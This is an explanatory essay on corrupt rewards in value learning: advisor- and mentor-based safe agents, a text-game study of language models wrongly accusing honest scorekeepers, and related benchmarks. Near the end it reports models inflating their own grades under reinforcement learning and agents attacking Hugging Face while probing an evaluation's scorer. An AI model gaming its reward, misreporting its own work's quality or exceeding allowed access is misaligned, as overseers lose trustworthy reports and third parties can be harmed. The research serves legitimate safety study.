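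Kosoy also allows for corrupt states, in which both the advisor and the reward signal are unreliable. The robot treats these states as worthless dead ends, so it would stay out of the shower whatever the sensor reads there. This works only if the advisor never takes an action that leads to a corrupt state, which Kosoy admits is unrealistic for people. This assumption also makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because the advisor can already avoid all of them.

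The results cover finite MDPs. A merely sane advisor is not enough in every environment. Suppose a robot has 1,000 steps in total. It loads a cart with mops and sponges, one item per step, then locks the cart and earns rewards for as many steps as it spent loading. In one environment, the average reward per step equals the share of mops, and in the other it equals the share of sponges. The best plan is to load 500 of the right item, for a total reward of 500.

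An advisor may know which item is right but toss a coin each time, because one wrong item reduces the reward by only 1. The advisor then behaves the same way in both environments, and no rewards appear until the cart is locked, so the robot can't tell beforehand which environment it is in. If mops make up a share m of the items it loads over 500 steps, it earns 500m in one environment and 500 × (1 − m) in the other, so in at least one of them it falls at least 250 short of the maximum of 500.

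The advisor must also remain sane in situations that the robot has created. An advisor who knows nothing about nuclear reactors can't safely take over while the robot is building one. Kosoy has suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the robot would have to continue in the same way. The robot could then carry out only plans that it could explain to the advisor. It might still mislead the advisor by writing down only the arguments for a plan.

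### Safe eventually or safe from the start

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen doubts that any value learner can be certain to stay safe. Cohen imagines an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance that they will produce that sequence.

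The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. It could still be safe in the long run (asymptotically), because such errors are rare and a competent learner with enough data should be able to allow for them. Cohen says this particular risk is worth taking, and that the argument is about what kind of guarantee designers should try to prove.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically", since its regret is bounded at each finite horizon. An asymptotic guarantee alone would not rule out a disaster on the first day. Kosoy's and Cohen's claims are compatible, because Kosoy's bound allows a small probability of disaster and Cohen denies only that this probability can be zero. Another commenter objected to the title for this reason and suggested looking for a guarantee that the agent is nearly optimal by a certain time with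 high probability. A risk of one in a billion per day, for example, leaves a 99.996% chance of getting through a century safely.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite MDP. Their agent considers the most probable environments that together cover a set share of its posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than the agent's pessimistic plan would. It always defers if every policy's worst case is zero.

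The agent's long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, provided a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. The proof pairs the real environment with a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and gives a reward of zero forever afterwards. Observations made before the event cannot change the relative probability of the two environments. If the agent's set of environments includes the twin,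 the worst-case reward after causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the advisor.

The probability that the agent causes the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − share of the posterior considered) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the real environment and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider 99.99999% of its posterior. The designers could reduce this requirement by letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the real environment becomes more probable. As with other cautious agents, this applies to good events too.

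Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve a similar effect more simply. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has been earning high rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and a great deal to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and a robot earns 0.5 per step. It estimates that a new plan has a 99.9% chance of earning 1 per step and a 0.1% chance of earning −1,000 per step. The plan's expected value is about zero, so the robot rejects it. If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the mentor takes over.

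The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Cohen and Hutter did not give such a rate. The newer agent also lets a mentor be the first to cause any simple event, so it is only as safe as its mentors.

The mentors' share of steps slowly falls to zero. Under the theorem's schedule with γ = 0.99, by step one million a mentor takes over about once every 100 free steps and acts for about 230 steps each time, so mentors are still acting about 70% of the time. At step one billion, their share is about 26%.

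### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that must eventually stop asking for help needs a way to apply old advice to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also shows that when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, the rate of asking and the regret can both fall to zero.

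*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The number of states can be infinite, so the agent may never see the same one twice. The agent uses a measure of how similar two states are, and asks a mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen. Both the average regret per step and the rate of asking fall to zero. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even with a mediocre advisor.

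The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. If it takes d numbers to describe a state, the limit on regret over T steps grows as T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 when d is 1 and about 530,000 when d is 10.

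## Language models asked whether a scorekeeper is lying

An owner who doubts a robot's reward sensor can check one of its readings independently, but the check only helps if the robot draws the right conclusion from it. In September 2026, Arman Nik Khah tested whether language models draw the right conclusion. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* turns the corrupt-reward problem into a short text game in which one verified result reveals whether a scorekeeper is honest.

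### One history with two explanations

In each round, the player picks one of two options. One is worth 1 point and the other 0, but the player sees only what a scorekeeper reports. Through round 4, the reports are accurate and the values stay the same. After that, the options may swap values, and the scorekeeper may permanently switch to reporting the opposite of each result. Either, both or neither of these changes can happen.

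The table shows a history from the paper and the points each choice would really have earned under two explanations. Options C and D are new in rounds 7 and 8.

| Round | Choice | Reported points | Real points if the values swapped | Real points if the scorekeeper is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
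| 6 | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations predict the same reports, as in the mirror environments of Everitt and colleagues, so playing longer won't help.

Suppose an independent check shows that round 5 earned 0 points. The scorekeeper also reported 0, so it is honest. M was worth 1 in round 3 and 0 in round 5, so the values must have swapped. If the check had shown 1 point instead, the scorekeeper would be lying, M would still be the better of the old options, and D would be better than C.

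The other two situations also produce the same history as each other. The reports keep favouring M if nothing changed, and they also do so if the values swapped and the scorekeeper began lying. A player who says "lying" whenever the reports flip is therefore right in two of the four situations.

### How the test works

Nik Khah built 64 versions of the game, which differed in details such as the option letters and which round the record checked. Each version appeared in all four situations and in four wordings: a terse log, meeting minutes, a narrative and a sports commentary. The model had to answer with one letter for "honest" or another for "lying". Nik Khah counted whichever of the two letters the model gave the higher probability as its answer, so the model could not reason in writing.

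Besides the main version with a verified record, each history had four control versions:

- One left out the record, to find out what the model assumes without it.
- One had no record but stated outright what had happened, to check that the model could read the task.
- One stated what had happened and also included the record.
- One included the record and a reminder that swaps and lies were about equally common.

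A second question about the new options brought the total to 10,240 prompts per model. The main results come from two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right only 62% of the time even when the prompt included the answer, so Nik Khah did not interpret its other results.

### Honest scorekeepers accused

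The table shows how often each model judged the scorekeeper correctly when the prompt included the record. The figures in brackets are for prompts that included the answer instead.

| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, nothing changed | 84% (100%) | 62% (100%) | 74% (96%) |
| Honest, values swapped | 76% (96%) | 42% (89%) | 52% (74%) |
| Lying, values unchanged | 93% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (100%) |
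| Lying, values swapped | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (98%) |

The errors in the first row are the hardest to excuse. Qwen 72B called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, even though the reports never flipped and the record matched the scorekeeper's report. Without any record, it did so only 19% of the time. Evidence that cleared the scorekeeper doubled the accusations, and evidence of lying raised them to 100%. A learner that updates correctly can't become more suspicious whichever way a check turns out. Llama made the same mistake, going from 16% without a record to 26% with one that cleared the scorekeeper. Qwen 32B correctly became less suspicious, going from 36% to 16%.

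When the reports had flipped, a record that cleared the scorekeeper reduced accusations in all three models, from 100% to 58% for Qwen 72B. The models used the record but gave it too little weight when it favoured the scorekeeper.

The reminder that swaps and lies were equally common barely helped. When the values had swapped and the scorekeeper was honest, it lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 9 points, left Qwen 72B's unchanged and raised Llama's by 3 points.

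### Details that should not matter

A record that checks either round 5 or round 6 is enough to show whether the scorekeeper is lying. But with an honest scorekeeper, Qwen 72B's accuracy was 33 to 35 percentage points lower when the record checked round 6 than when it checked round 5, and Qwen 32B's was 24 to 28 points lower. Llama was more sensitive to the answer letters. Its accuracy fell by 21 to 32 points when the letter for "honest" came after the letter for "lying" in the list of available letters.

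In the original 64 versions, the checked round and the answer letter always varied together. Nik Khah noticed this and ran another set with the letters reversed, which separated the two effects. When the scorekeeper lied, neither detail changed accuracy by more than 3.5 points. Nik Khah cannot explain why the two families of models respond to different details.

The results also depended on the wording. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B correctly classified 81% of honest scorekeepers as honest in the sports commentary but only 38% in the meeting minutes. With the narrative wording, Qwen 32B classified every honest scorekeeper correctly but missed about a quarter of the liars, so the bias towards suspicion isn't universal even among these models.

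When nothing had changed and the prompt said so, Llama was right 96% of the time, but adding a record that agreed with the scorekeeper lowered this to 71%. Llama had to look up the scorekeeper's report in the history to compare it with the record, but it could have answered without the record.

### Which results survive the author's own rules

Before the main runs, Nik Khah registered three rules for reading the results. The first rejects a run if a model does better with the record alone than with both the record and the printed answer, since this could mean that the prompt leaks the answer in some other way. The second requires a score of at least 90% when the answer is printed. Under the third, if a model without a record tends to answer "lying" whenever the reports flip, its results must be compared with the 50% scored by a player who always does so. All three models showed this tendency,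 but with the record they scored between 76% and 87% overall.

The first two rules don't specify whether they apply to a model's average or to each situation separately. All three models pass on their averages. Taken situation by situation, the rules discount three of the six results for honest scorekeepers:

- Qwen 72B's 42% and Llama's 52% with swapped values, because these models scored below 90% there even with the answer printed.
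- Llama's 74% with nothing changed, because it did worse when the prompt also printed the answer.

Nik Khah admits first reading the rules in the way that made the result look better. On the stricter reading, the evidence comes from the two Qwen models. Qwen 72B's 62% is the most convincing figure, because the same model scored 100% on those histories when the answer was printed.

Nik Khah had registered a prediction of 65% before the discounted result of 42%, expecting that a low score from an earlier run with 16 versions of the game was a fluke. The 42% was therefore at least not singled out as surprising only after the fact.

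### From a verdict to a choice

An agent that knows its scorekeeper is lying should reverse the reports. In the history above, that means choosing D, which the scorekeeper reported as worth 0. Nik Khah tested whether the models do this by asking them, in a separate prompt, which of the new options was worth a point. Even when the models had correctly said that the scorekeeper was lying, they mostly believed its next report. In those cases, the Qwen models chose the right option only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama did so 37% to 44% of the time.

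An agent that did act on these verdicts could do even worse. Suppose 10% of a robot's sensors report the opposite of the truth, and the robot judges each sensor as Qwen 72B judged the scorekeeper when nothing had changed. Out of 1,000 sensors, it would correctly reverse the 100 faulty ones but also reverse about 345 of the 900 working ones. If it trusted every sensor, it would be wrong about only 100. At these error rates, judging the sensors this way is better than trusting them all only if more than about 28% are faulty.

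### Tests on newer models

The Qwen and Llama models in the game are open-weight models from 2024. They had to answer in one step and had not been trained in the game, where false accusations could have reduced their reward. The results therefore don't show how current models would do with time to reason, or whether training would remove the bias. Three models from two families are also too few to show whether larger models are more suspicious.

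Several newer tests resemble this game, but none repeats it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models stories in which two sources disagreed about a fact. When a trusted record stated the fact, 11 of the models were right at least 96% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol was always right. This task is easier than Nik Khah's question, because the record contains the answer and the model doesn't have to judge whether anyone is honest.

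Without the record, the models could go by the sources' past accuracy. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. If these rates are their true reliability, the odds favour the better source by 7 to 1, so swapping the two track records should reverse the model's choice. The swap changed the share of choices by 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. Yet all three could identify the more reliable source at least 98% of the time, so a model can know which source is better without acting on it, as with the new options in Nik Khah's game.

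Other researchers have measured how often models reject correct information. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) secretly altered the results of mathematical tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were using. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the models had to recheck their work before submitting it, both got every altered problem right, and each wrongly distrusted a correct tool result in only 1 of 31 problems. That rate is far lower than Qwen 72B's 38%, but the Claude models had easier ways to check. They could redo the calculation themselves or repeat the tool call, which gave the true result because the fault affected only one call.

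Models show the same bias towards suspicion when they review someone else's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught more than 99% of the planted errors but also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully someone had checked it, they rejected 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rejected fewer correct recommendations, 22% and 26%, but these rates rose to 30% and 37% with the most elaborate account.

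Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two thirds. Three of the five models still became more suspicious as the account grew more detailed.

Models tend to make the opposite mistake when nobody asks them to judge a source. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web for answers, replacing the correct answers in the search results with plausible false ones. On average, the models repeated the false answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false answers.

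With extended reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model still adopted 58% of the false answers, down from 76% without it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), two small reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the choice of a predictor whose stated accuracy was 0%. The models should have ruled that choice out, but they became more likely to pick it.

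These tasks differ in too many ways to show that asking about honesty makes models suspicious. But they do show that we can't take a low rate of false accusations in one setting as a sign of good judgement, since a model that believes everything never accuses anyone.

### When the model keeps its own score

A model can also be its own scorekeeper. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning under three conditions:

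- The reward was an outside score for the model's answer.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

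If a model can always give itself a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most 0.2, then it loses at least 0.8 in reward on each step of honest work, whatever the discount rate. The trick is also easy to find, because the model only has to write a higher number.

On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its real score was about 0.05. With outside rewards, its reward and real score were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average real score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. More than half of the inflation was present without any incentive to inflate, so separating the grade from the reward didn't make the models accurate judges of their own work.

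Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can quickly make a model's self-assessment meaningless. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would set out to tamper with its reward, because the training directly rewarded giving high grades. The later versions of o3, by contrast, adjusted their behaviour to what they believed an outside grader wanted.

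A model with an outside scorer may first have to find out how that scorer works. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal the answer keys.
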